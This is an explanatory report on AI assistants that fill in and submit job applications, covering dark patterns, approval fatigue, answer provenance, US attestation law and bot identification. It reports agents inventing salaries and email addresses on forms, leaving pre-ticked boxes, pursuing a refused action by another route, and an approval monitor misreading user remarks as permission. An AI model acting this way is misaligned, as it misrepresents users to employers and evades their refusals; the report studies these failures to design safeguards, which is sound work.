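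Ruth also can't tell from reading the form where an answer came from. The salary field contains $50,000 whether she chose that figure or the model made it up. A useful notice has to mark the answers that don't match what she has supplied.

### Pre-ticked boxes

The mailing-list box on Ruth's form is a *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on a page with a similar box. Four agents built on general-purpose models left it ticked. Two of these noticed the box but didn't change it because it was already ticked. The other two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped to ask the user.

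People avoided the pre-ticked box 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when supervising a recording of Operator. The study had only 22 participants, so about ten people faced the box in each condition. Much of the improvement across the study came from people stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which would also have stopped some harmless tasks.

An assistant could instead deal with the box itself. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes Veer, a program that checks an agent's actions before they happen. It looks for cases where the action is right but the state of the page gives it an extra consequence. For example, Ruth wants the form submitted, but submitting it with the box ticked also signs her up for marketing.

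On Ruth's form, Veer would work roughly like this:

1. It records what her original instruction allows. Text on the page can clarify what she meant but can't add permissions.
2. When the agent is about to press submit, it predicts everything the click would commit her to and finds the mailing list.
3. It decides what must change (the box) and what must stay the same (her answers), and plans every step before touching the page.
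4. It unticks the box, checks that this worked, and returns control to the agent.

Yang and colleagues ran it on two collections of imitation websites containing dark patterns. The last two columns count the tasks the agent completed without any of the unwanted outcomes.

| Test | Dark pattern succeeded, no defence | With Veer | Safely completed, no defence | With Veer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one pattern at a time (88 cases) | 29.5% | 4.5% | 60.2% | 85.2% |
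| TrickyArena, several at once (68 cases) | 54.4% | 14.7% | 38.2% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept (315 cases) | 37.5% | 0.3% | 28.6% | 41.0% |

The results most relevant to Ruth involve extras attached to something the user wanted. In 37 of 45 cases without a defence, the agent paid for a donation that the shop had added to the cart unasked. With Veer, it never did. The agent accepted unnecessary terms on a health site in all six cases without Veer and in none with it. One confusing design on a news site misled the agent all three times, with or without Veer.

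Changing the page worked much better than refusing to proceed. When Yang and colleagues had Veer block suspect actions without fixing the cause, the share of tasks completed on the first test fell from 86.4% to 51.1%. An assistant that refused to submit any form with a ticked marketing box would leave many of Ruth's applications unsent.

Veer can only correct settings it can see and change. If the company adds every applicant to its mailing list without mentioning it on the page, there is nothing to untick. If the form won't submit unless the box is ticked, the assistant has to ask Ruth whether the job is worth the emails. If the assistant can clear the box, the notice should still mention the change, because she might want the emails, but reading about it takes her a second and she doesn't have to decide anything.

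### How often people press "yes"

Programmers have had the most practice at approving what AI agents do. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, but gives no sample or method for the figure. The figure is also hard to interpret, because a perfectly careful user would accept 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless.

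Anthropic reports *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns toolmakers that someone who keeps pressing "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so the habit isn't evidence that they want the tool to decide alone.

Many users eventually turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping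 in when necessary. That may work for code, but a user can't step in halfway through submitting a form.

The same research found that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from developers' use of its models and had Claude classify each one from its context. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 73% of them. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The researchers couldn't see what happened after an action, and they couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

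Nearly half of these calls were for software engineering. The 0.8% is also a share of actions, not of tasks. If an assistant takes 125 actions to complete a job application and only the submission is irreversible, then 0.8% of its actions are irreversible even though every application includes an irreversible action.

### Warnings people stop seeing

Approval fatigue resembles *habituation*, a weakening response to something people see repeatedly. In the brain-imaging study *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that visual processing of a security warning dropped sharply after only the second exposure. In a three-week field experiment reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warning's appearance kept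 changing.

Time away from warnings partly restored attention from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over a working week, according to a passage of the study reproduced in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018).

Requests that look familiar may be the least likely to get informed approval. *Trained to accept?* reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool were shown different versions of a consent request. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. An assistant that shows Ruth the same box for every employer, with only the company's name changed, is probably training her to press "yes". Varying the colours might help, but putting whatever is unusual about each form at the top would help more.

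### Code can fail a test

Results from coding tools apply only partly to job forms. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, and can usually review it before release. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Ruth has no equivalent test, because the freight company's site will show her the same thank-you message whether the salary on the form is right or made up.

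Nearly every wrong answer on a job form gives no sign that it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of error in programming. In the study, 36 people completed tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that still passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones and remained highly confident, sometimes after running generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

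In other ways, Ruth's task is easier than a programmer's. Someone overseeing an agent through a long task has to keep track of its plan, its goals and what it has already done, which is more than current interfaces support, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Ruth has to check a page or two of facts about herself. She needs no expertise to know whether she has a work permit, and she approves one submission per application instead of dozens of commands. She could well catch more errors than the programmers did if the notice draws her attention to the right answers.

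### Making it easy to say no

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the design of the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Placing options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach. A notice with a large "Submit" button and a small link to the details would similarly push Ruth towards submitting without opening the details.

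If refusing approval discards a form that took the assistant ten minutes to complete, the user has a reason to let a doubtful answer through. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts and staged steps whenever the task permits. Keeping the form as a draft would preserve most of the assistant's work when the user refuses.

A refusal also has to stop the agent from pursuing the same action by another route. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Claude Code's automatic mode includes an instruction not to work around a blocked action, and stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If Ruth declines to apply to the freight company, her assistant shouldn't find the same vacancy on a job board the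 next morning and ask again.

### Two notices for the same form

Suppose the assistant has completed the freight company's form. Ruth has told it that she would accept $50,000, but not that she wants to ask for $58,000. A bad notice might read:

> **Your application is ready!**
>
> We used your résumé to complete the bookkeeper application. Everything looks great, and early applicants do better!
>
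> **[Submit now]** Review details

This is false because the résumé contains no salary. The confirmation prompt leaves out the mailing list and the certification, hurries her, and has no button for refusing.

A better one might read:

> **Send this application for the bookkeeper job at the freight company?**
>
> **Please check:** Expected salary, $50,000. You gave this as the lowest salary you would accept, not as the salary you want. [Change]
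>
> **For you to tick:** A box certifying that everything in the form is true. [Read all answers]
>
> **Changed:** The form had a ticked box that would add you to a mailing list. It is now unticked.
>
> **From the profile you approved:** Name, email address, telephone number, work permit (yes).
>
> **Left blank:** Ethnicity, sex and disability, all optional.
>
> **After sending:** You can't edit your answers, and only the company can withdraw the application. You haven't applied here before.
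>
> The vacancy closes on Friday. Nothing goes out unless you press "Send".
>
> [Don't send] [Keep as draft] [Send]

Software should take the answers in the notice from the form itself, as the Verifiable Action Card does with recipients and amounts, and identify their sources by comparing them with Ruth's profile. If the model wrote the notice, it could present its own guess as Ruth's answer. The line about earlier applications also protects the recruiter, because it would reveal a duplicate application.

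### Does checking defeat the purpose?

Ruth would still save time with an assistant if she read every form before it was sent. If a form takes 15 minutes to complete and two to check, 200 applications would take her 50 hours by hand and less than seven with an assistant. But checking for that long is tedious, and she would probably stop reading long before the end.

The best way to reduce the work is to review reusable answers once, since an answer such as Ruth's telephone number is the same on every form. A general rule about spending is hard to settle in advance. In Yan's experiment, 35 people set such rules for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, and the rules didn't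 reliably save time.

A reusable answer can be wrong if the question changes. Ruth's "yes" may be correct when one employer asks whether she can legally work in the country, but wrong when the next asks whether she will need a visa sponsored. The assistant should show her the answer again whenever the question differs in substance from one she has already answered. Some answers, such as those about a notice period or a temporary permit, also need an expiry date.

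Approving applications in batches reduces interruptions, but it doesn't reduce reading much unless the assistant combines the answers the forms share. Suppose ten forms have 15 answers each, and 12 answers on each form come unchanged from Ruth's profile. If the assistant combines those, she has 30 answers left to check instead of 150, which takes a few minutes in the evening. Her attention may also recover somewhat between evenings. The assistant should show urgent applications separately and display a button to approve all ten only after the 30 answers.

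Flagging only new or uncertain answers goes further, but its value depends on how many of the errors the flags cover. Suppose Ruth catches half of all errors when she reads a whole form. With flags, she catches 90% of the errors in flagged answers but only 10% of the others, because she barely looks at those. If the flags cover 80% of errors, she catches 74% overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and reads much less. If they cover fewer than half, she would catch more errors by reading the whole form. The concern about unflagged answers is realistic, since Tang and colleagues found that people supervising an agent concentrated on the path it had chosen and noticed fewer manipulative designs than people working alone.

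A model's own judgement isn't a safe basis for these flags. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a model in place of a human approver. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A model could easily make the same mistake with "at least $50,000". Comparing answers with Ruth's profile word for word would catch that mistake, but it would also flag too many answers.

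Reading a record afterwards takes Ruth the least time, but it can't stop a mistake from reaching the employer. The record also has to be short. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. Ruth needs a copy of what each employer received, with any new answers at the top, rather than a list of the buttons the assistant pressed.

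For routine applications on sites that allow editing, such a record may be all the review she needs. For a certified form that she can't change, the record comes too late to replace her approval. She will still want it before an interview, because the recruiter will have answers that she may not have typed herself.

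## Whose statement a submitted form is

If Ruth's AI assistant fills in a job application for her, she may not have typed any of the answers. A recruiter who reads that she has a work permit and wants $50,000 a year will still assume that she wrote them. The form also includes an *attestation*, a statement signed in her name that the answers are true.

The fields on a form fall into four kinds, depending on where the answer came from:

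- **Supplied facts** come from the user, such as a telephone number copied from her résumé.
- **Inferred facts** are ones the assistant worked out or guessed, such as the salary she wants.
- **Composed text** is prose the assistant wrote, such as her reasons for wanting the job.
- **Certifications and signatures** vouch for the other answers or commit her to something.

The employer can't see which kind it is reading.

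### Ruth's form, field by field

The assistant can answer the work-permit question from Ruth's profile if she has answered the same question before and her permit is still valid. It can't infer the answer from her surname, her address or a past job in the country, because none of these shows that she has a permit now. If the profile has no answer, the assistant has to leave the field blank until she gives one.

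Suppose the company asks how many years of bookkeeping experience Ruth has. Her résumé shows four years of half-time work followed by five years full-time. That is nine years by the calendar, or seven if the half-time years count as half. The assistant can calculate both figures, but it hasn't been told which one the company wants, and if the vacancy requires eight years, Ruth qualifies only by the first count. She should choose, because she will have to defend the figure at an interview. *FormFactory* mentions a cruder software error, in which résumé-parsing tools record an internship as full-time employment.

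The section on ethnicity, sex and disability is optional, and the assistant must leave it blank unless Ruth has supplied answers and asked it to use them. A guess based on her name could be wrong, and a correct guess would disclose something she may have wanted to keep private. The assistant must not select "prefer not to say" either, because she hasn't given that answer.

Only Ruth can certify the form. Who types an answer about a permit doesn't affect whether it is true, but "I certify that everything in this form is true" implies that the signer knows what the form contains. If she hasn't read it, the certification is misleading even if every answer is correct. The assistant may click the box for her once she has read the answers and told it to.

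Whether text that the assistant composes is Ruth's own statement depends on what she does with it. Applicants have always had help with cover letters, and a letter that a friend drafted becomes the applicant's own when she reads it, agrees with it and sends it. The same standard works for a letter drafted by software. But Ruth's profile probably doesn't record why she wants to work for a particular freight company, so if the assistant writes a paragraph about her motives and she doesn't read it, the letter gives motives that the assistant made up.

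### A job bot at breakfast

404 Media's *‘I Applied to 2,843 Roles’* is an early account of using a bot to apply for jobs. In 2024 its reporter started the bot, AIHawk, on a laptop in a restaurant and let it apply for jobs on LinkedIn while he ate. It submitted 17 applications in an hour.

In an application to Alpha Lion, a sports nutrition company, the bot stated that the reporter could legally work in the United States, preferred remote work and had not served in the military. Those facts may have come from settings he had entered. The bot had found the vacancy itself moments earlier, and it wrote that he was "particularly drawn" to the company's commitment to personal excellence. While he was texting a friend, it told a jewellery company that its mission "resonates deeply with my professional values".

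Applicants can also adopt words that a model composed. *Employers to job seekers* (Abril, 2026) describes an outsourcing company, Oceans, that asked candidates to record a video on their most controversial personal conviction about the workplace. More than 300 replied, and most of the answers were so alike that the company concluded AI had written them. Candidates who read such a script on camera did make the statement, and an interviewer can fairly hold them to it, even though it wasn't the personal conviction the company had asked for.

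### How often assistants get answers wrong

The 2025 tests in *FormFactory* are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how small errors add up over a form. Leaving aside GPT-4o, which often refused the task, the models produced the right value for 94% to 99% of short text fields and 39% to 92% of tick-boxes. For whole forms the range was 58% to 73%. If errors were independent, a model with the best text score, 98.7% per field, would get a form with 15 such fields entirely right only about 82% of the time (0.987¹⁵).

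The scoring was also lenient, because the benchmark counted a value as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's output. A model that put Ruth's salary in the telephone field would still have received full marks for both fields if her number appeared elsewhere in the output. When the test measured clicks, accuracy on whole forms was about 1% or less.

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on live websites with 153 everyday tasks, including job applications. They blocked the final request so that no employer received anything. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, though much stronger models have come out since. A failure could mean that the agent gave a wrong answer, that it refused or that the site blocked it, so the failure rate isn't an error rate for answers.

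*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent does when it doesn't have the answer, which neither of the other tests was designed to find out. It used an imitation job application that required an email address. The user's prepared summary left the address out, though it was in other files the agent could open. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each submitted an invented address in all ten of its runs. When the summary included the address, Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed every application correctly.

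Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got the address right, but when the summary was incomplete, its score for disclosing private information rose from 12.6% to 40.5%. Cheong and colleagues suggest that models invent an email address because it has a predictable format, and search for something like an insurance number because it is harder to guess. On that reasoning, a salary is among the easiest fields to invent. An invented salary is also harder to detect because it looks like any other, whereas someone may notice an invented email address when the recruiter's reply bounces or reaches a stranger.

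*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Models from Google and the Qwen family often filled in missing information without asking or mentioning it, while the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions. Stating an assumption is less useful when the assistant is submitting a form. It can tell Ruth that it assumed $50,000, but the salary field has no room for an explanation, so the recruiter sees only the number.

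Some of this behaviour may come from how developers score agents. An earlier version of a benchmark used for *Fara-1.5* penalised an agent for stopping at a page of customer details, even when it could continue only by making up personal information. The developers changed the scoring so that stopping there counts as success. In *ClawBench*, an agent that stops before the final step generally fails. This scoring is reasonable if the user's files contain every answer, but training an agent mainly on such tasks would do little to teach it when to leave a field blank.

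### Checking where an answer came from

Cheong and colleagues also had a separate model check each form just before submission. It compared each field with the summary the user had provided and cleared any optional field that the summary didn't support. This cut both measured kinds of unauthorised disclosure by more than 96% without lowering the share of tasks completed.

For attestation, though, accurate answers matter more than getting the form submitted, and the check was designed with the opposite priority. It always let required fields through so that forms would still go out, including the field with the invented email addresses. In one set of runs, GPT-5.4 filled in the required field for professional experience with an employer's name and a job title that weren't in the summary, and the check passed them.

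*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a more cautious design for a similar form. Its system, EZCollegeApp, suggests answers with citations, but students remain the "final authors" and submit the forms themselves. The paper gives misrepresentation as one reason for not automating submission. Citations make supplied facts easy to spot, and an answer without one is probably a guess. Citations are less helpful with inferences, since "nine years" could have a citation to Ruth's résumé and still not be the figure she would choose.

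### "She delegated it, so she said it"

A service that invents an answer has an obvious defence, which is that the user asked it to apply. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Ruth told the assistant to apply for jobs.
2. Applying for a job involves answering the employer's questions.
3. Someone who authorises a task also authorises the steps it requires.
4. What a helper states with a person's authority counts as that person's own statement.
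5. So every answer on the form is Ruth's statement.

The first two premises are true. The third is true of typing, clicking and copying her telephone number, since she can't have wanted the application without them. But applying for the job didn't require the assistant to invent a salary, because it could have asked her, so asking it to apply didn't authorise it to make one up.

The fourth premise can mean either that a person is responsible for correcting an answer or that they asserted it. If a secretary mistypes a price in a manager's letter, the manager has to correct it or perhaps honour it, but nobody would call the manager a liar. In the same way, Ruth can be responsible for correcting an answer without having asserted it. The argument is therefore fairly convincing about responsibility but not about honesty.

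If an assistant enters a salary of $50,000 on an applicant's form and she never sees it, the company is entitled to treat the figure as hers until she corrects it, because it has no way of knowing otherwise. She didn't misrepresent anything when the form was submitted, but she should correct the figure once she finds out. If she keeps quiet because it suits her, it becomes fully her statement.

Next, suppose the assistant finds a medical letter among her files and ticks "yes" in the disability section. The answer is true, but she would have refused to give it. It is even harder to call this her statement than the invented salary, because the assistant had no authority to answer for her using a document she hadn't offered for that purpose. She also can't fully undo the disclosure, because the company now knows about her disability.

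The third case is an answer that the service's design made likely, for example through an instruction like Hwang and colleagues' to make up reasonable values. If an auto-apply service used that instruction and 5% of forms asked for something missing from the user's profile, it would send about 5,000 invented answers in every 100,000 applications. The service chose the instruction and could have predicted that total, but Ruth couldn't have predicted which of her applications would contain an invented answer. Her delegation doesn't excuse the service, particularly if it never told her that it guesses missing answers.

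If users could disown answers, anyone who lied on a form could blame the assistant. A dishonest applicant could choose a tool known to exaggerate and then avoid looking at what it wrote. Employers also can't investigate who typed each field. These are good reasons to hold users to their forms by default and to expect them to show that an answer wasn't theirs. A record of what the assistant did would help honest users show this. But Ruth's failure to look at a field doesn't show that she wanted a false answer in it.

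### What American law attributes to the user

The law in most US states starts from something close to the fourth premise. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments extend this to acts of the person's *electronic agent*, a program that acts without an individual's review. In one of their examples, a computer automatically orders goods when inventory data meets set conditions and signs the order with a person's name. Both the order and the signature are attributable to that person.

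If the Act applies, Ruth's application is probably attributable to her, including the salary figure she never saw. The comments treat an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. They add that if AI lets programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", courts may interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for that.

Attributing a form to someone still requires proof, and the name on it may not be enough. The Markup received two completely different résumés with the same name, postal address and telephone number, so presumably at least one wasn't genuine.

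The Act also assumes a person behind the tool. WritersWeekly's *An AI Bot Applied for a Job at Our Company???* reproduces an application from "Hazel", an AI agent offering to write book descriptions. The form required client references, and Hazel had none and wrote that it would not invent any. It also described itself as having "no legal entity", so if one of its statements had been false, the company would have had to find whoever ran it.

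Under section 9, even when a record is attributed to Ruth, its effect depends on the circumstances and on other law. An electronic signature counts only if a person intended to sign. For contracts, according to the comments on section 14, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If the freight company's software offered Ruth a job and her assistant accepted, the two programs could form a contract even if no person had looked at either message.

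That reasoning suits an order for goods better than a certification of answers that don't exist yet. The Act also keeps existing requirements for sworn statements. In the commissioners' example, a court clerk is in the room with the signer and administers the oath before adding an electronic signature.

### Is a job application a "transaction"?

The Act covers only records that relate to a *transaction*, which it defines as actions between two or more persons relating to business, commercial or governmental affairs. All the examples in the comments are sales or other exchanges, and the comments exclude "unilateral" acts. An application might look unilateral, because Ruth sends it and the company may never answer.

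A job application probably counts. The comments' examples of unilateral acts, such as making a will, may involve nobody else, whereas an application goes to a company and concerns its hiring. The comments also say to read "business" broadly. The Act requires both sides to have agreed to deal electronically, and a company shows its willingness by putting its form online.

An *automated transaction* is a narrower category, covering only records that no individual reviews in the ordinary course of forming a contract, performing one or fulfilling an obligation. An application normally does none of these things, because it only invites the company to consider the applicant. So section 9 can apply to Ruth's form even if the rules for automated transactions don't.

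This matters for section 10, whose correction rule might seem to help her. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the error's effect if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The Vermont General Assembly's *Effect of change or error*, current through the 2026 session, is one state's version of the section.

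The rule almost certainly doesn't cover a salary that Ruth's own assistant made up. It applies to errors that individuals make, and the comments leave an electronic agent's errors mainly to the general law of mistake. The assistant is also Ruth's agent, not the freight company's. Ruth would have a stronger case if she had mistyped the figure herself on a page with no review step, but even then, an application probably wouldn't qualify as an automated transaction.

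The commissioners wanted to encourage whoever runs the machine to build in a confirmation screen. In 1999 that was usually the seller. Now the machine that needs the screen often acts for the individual, and the rule gives its maker no reason to add one.

### When a false answer comes to light

An error on a private company's form is rarely a crime, but federal forms carry more risk. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, a person who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. The law could cover an application for a federal job, but not normally one to a freight company.

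If Ruth's assistant invented an answer on a federal form without her knowledge, she didn't knowingly make a false statement. The program can't commit the offence either, since only persons can be punished under the law. But in *United States v. Puente* (1993), a federal appeals court held that someone who deliberately avoids reading a form before signing it can still be guilty of making the false statements in it. An applicant who switches off review because she suspects that the assistant exaggerates is in a much worse position than one who mistakenly trusted it.

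A false answer can also cost her money years later. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper dismissed an employee, who sued for age discrimination. During the case, the paper learned that she had copied confidential documents while she worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that this discovery didn't defeat her claim but did limit what she could recover. If an employer shows that it would have dismissed an employee for such misconduct alone, then in general she can't get the job back and can recover lost pay only up to the date the employer discovered the misconduct.

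That case concerned misconduct at work, but lower courts have applied the same rule to false job applications. Suppose the freight company hires Ruth at $50,000, later dismisses her for an unlawful reason, and six months after that finds an invented qualification on her form. If her case takes a year to reach judgment, her award for lost pay could fall from $50,000 to $25,000. Because the rule depends on what the company would have done, her innocence doesn't automatically protect her. But her innocence does make the rule harder for the company to use, because the company has to show that it would have dismissed someone over a software mistake.

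### Who bears the loss

Ruth usually bears the consequences of a false answer. The company can reject her or, in most of the United States, dismiss her without giving a reason, and it doesn't have to prove that she lied. The company bears the cost of wasted interviews, since suing an applicant would cost far more than an hour of a recruiter's time. The service usually loses nothing. Ruth might have a claim against it if it advertised accurate answers and its software made them up, but such services' terms commonly limit what they will pay.

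Suppose a service has 10,000 users who each send 200 applications, and 5% of these contain an invented answer that costs the user $20. Each user loses $200, which isn't worth a lawsuit, but together they lose $2 million. The service could probably prevent most of that for much less by asking a few more questions at sign-up. If users have to bear the loss, it therefore falls on the people least able to prevent it.

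The service shouldn't bear every loss. If Ruth tells the assistant to claim ten years' experience, or reads a false answer and approves it, it's fair that she bears the consequences. The employer should bear some of the loss when its own question caused the mistake. A company that asks for "years of experience" but means full-time years has little reason to complain if the answer is nine instead of seven.

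When a submitted answer has no source in anything the user supplied, the service is the natural party to remedy it. It could promise to refund its fee, tell the user at once and send a correction to the employer. To keep that promise, it would need a record of where every answer came from, and it could have used that record to catch most of the invented answers before submitting them.

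## What the site and the employer should be told

Suppose Ruth has read the freight company's form, corrected the salary and told her assistant to send it. The answers are now hers, but the company doesn't know that software visited its site, pressed the button or drafted her letter. It could learn these facts in three ways:

- **Identification** is a technical signal that tells the site's server that a visit is automated and who runs the software.
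- **Disclosure of submission** tells the recruiter that software sent the form.
- **Disclosure of authorship** tells the recruiter that software wrote some of the contents.

Each of these three disclosures can happen without the others. If the assistant identifies itself to the server, this is recorded in a traffic log that the recruiter never opens. If Ruth writes every answer herself and the assistant submits them overnight with a note saying so, the recruiter learns how the application was submitted, but the server may have logged the visit as a person's. If Ruth pastes in a chatbot's letter by hand and says at the bottom that a chatbot wrote it, she discloses authorship, but there was no automated visit. A company that calls its assistant "transparent" could mean any of the three.

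### Why a browser's name proves nothing

Every request from a browser includes lines of information called *headers*. One of them, User-Agent, names the software, such as Chrome on Windows. The server can't check this name, so anyone can write a program that sends the name Chrome or ChatGPT.

An assistant may give a site a false name for reasons other than hiding. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an assistant may run on the same engine as Chrome and use Chrome's name so that pages display properly, even though its maker would like sites to recognise it.

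Sites can also look at a visitor's IP address, the number that tells the server where to send its reply. Some makers of assistants publish lists of the addresses they use. But many rent computers from cloud companies, so an address may identify only the cloud company. An assistant that runs in Ruth's own browser uses her home connection. A maker could agree on a password with each site, but it would need to arrange one with every employer its users might apply to.

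### How a signed request works

Meunier, of the internet company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are writing a standard called Web Bot Auth for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical rules. It uses a pair of matching keys. A private key creates signatures, and a public key lets anyone check them. For Ruth's application, it would work like this:

1. The assistant's maker publishes the public key at a fixed web address and keeps the private key secret.
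2. Before each request, the assistant's software signs a few details with the private key. These include the name of the company's site, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The assistant sends the signature along with the request, in extra headers.
4. The company's server fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature. An impostor could copy the address but couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key.
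5. The site decides whether to allow the visit, slow it down or block it.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed those details. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show whether the software is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It doesn't identify Ruth either. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because sites could use it to track that person.

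The signature also doesn't normally cover the form's contents. If it covers only the basic details, it is valid for any request to the same site until it expires, whether the request fetches a logo or submits a form that gives a salary of $50,000. The maker can add a *digest*, a short code computed from the contents, to what it signs. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. It seems worthwhile for an assistant that submits forms, since a stored digest could help settle a later dispute about what the assistant sent.

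Most requests have no signature. Meunier and Major warn that a site can't infer anything from a missing signature, because the visitor could be a person, an honest program or a disguised one. Web Bot Auth therefore helps sites recognize programs from honest makers but can't expose the others. If sites block every assistant that signs, honest makers will have a reason to stop signing.

The standard is also late. Nati Elimelech's blog post *web-bot-auth* gives April 30, 2026 as the date for sending it to the Task Force's steering group, but Meunier and Major's draft was still with the working group in September. According to Elimelech, some large services already check signatures, including Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel. A small freight company that uses one of them could benefit from the checks without anyone there knowing about them.

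### How many assistants identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. Of these, only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. According to its entry in the index, *ChatGPT Agent*, these signed requests can still show an ordinary Chrome-like name. A site that reads only that name would take the visitor for a person using Chrome, but checking the signature would show that the visit came from ChatGPT.

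Seven of the 30 products published stable names and address ranges that sites could check. Six used Chrome-like names and home or local connections, so their visits resembled a person's. (Amazon threatened legal action over one browser agent, Perplexity's Comet, for not identifying itself.)

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Some of the 21 may do so anyway. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers used public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour.

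Less prominent agents seem to identify themselves less often. In August 2026, eCommerceNews reported that D3 Research had found that 95.8% of 2,175 known agents gave sites no way to verify their identity beyond the name they supplied.

### What recruiters hear at present

LinkedIn began rolling out its Premium Apply Assistant in June 2026. The tool picks out suitable jobs for paying members, fills in parts of the application and can write an introductory letter. It also marks how ready each part is, and the member then submits the application. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users* that LinkedIn assures members that "Draft creation and AI assistance are not shown to recruiters." LinkedIn can identify its own tool's drafts, but the tool's authorship is not disclosed to the employer.

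Auto-apply services tend not to disclose that a bot completed the application, according to 311 Institute's *This bot completes thousands of job applications while you sleep*. Recruiters sometimes work it out anyway, because the application arrives seconds after the job is posted or the candidate doesn't remember applying. One recruiter described recommending candidates to a company and then learning that a bot had already applied for them without their knowledge, which meant he could no longer represent them.

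Recruiters disagree about whether a candidate's use of AI matters. One chief executive in the same article considers it a sign that the candidate isn't serious. Another recruiter doesn't care how a résumé reaches her "as long as the person is a valid person".

Some employers ask applicants to limit their use of AI. In early 2025 Anthropic asked candidates not to use AI assistants while applying, because it wanted to gauge their interest in the company and see how they wrote without help. By that summer it had relaxed this policy and asked them to write a first draft themselves before using Claude to refine it.

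When an assistant finds a request like this, it should stop and show Ruth the employer's rule. She can then write the answers herself or decide not to apply. If the form has a box confirming that the applicant used no AI, the assistant would make that statement false by ticking it.

OpenAI's January 2025 rules for its web agent Operator prohibited people from using it to deceive others, including by "falsely representing to others the extent to which they are engaging with an agent". Under that wording, Ruth would not have been allowed to deny that an agent had filled in her form, but she apparently would not have had to mention the agent if nobody asked.

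### Does a form "interact" with a recruiter?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than OpenAI's rule. Since August 2, 2026, it has required *providers* of AI systems, normally the companies that make them, to design any system meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty falls on the provider, not Ruth, and can apply to an American company if people in the EU use the system's output, as they would if Ruth applied for a job in Dublin.

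It isn't clear that sending a form counts as interacting. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe interaction as a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive. One message and one reply can be enough, and the AI system can send the first. Direct interaction typically happens in or near real time. A job form fits this description poorly, because it goes into a database, the recruiter may open it a week later, and any reply goes to Ruth.

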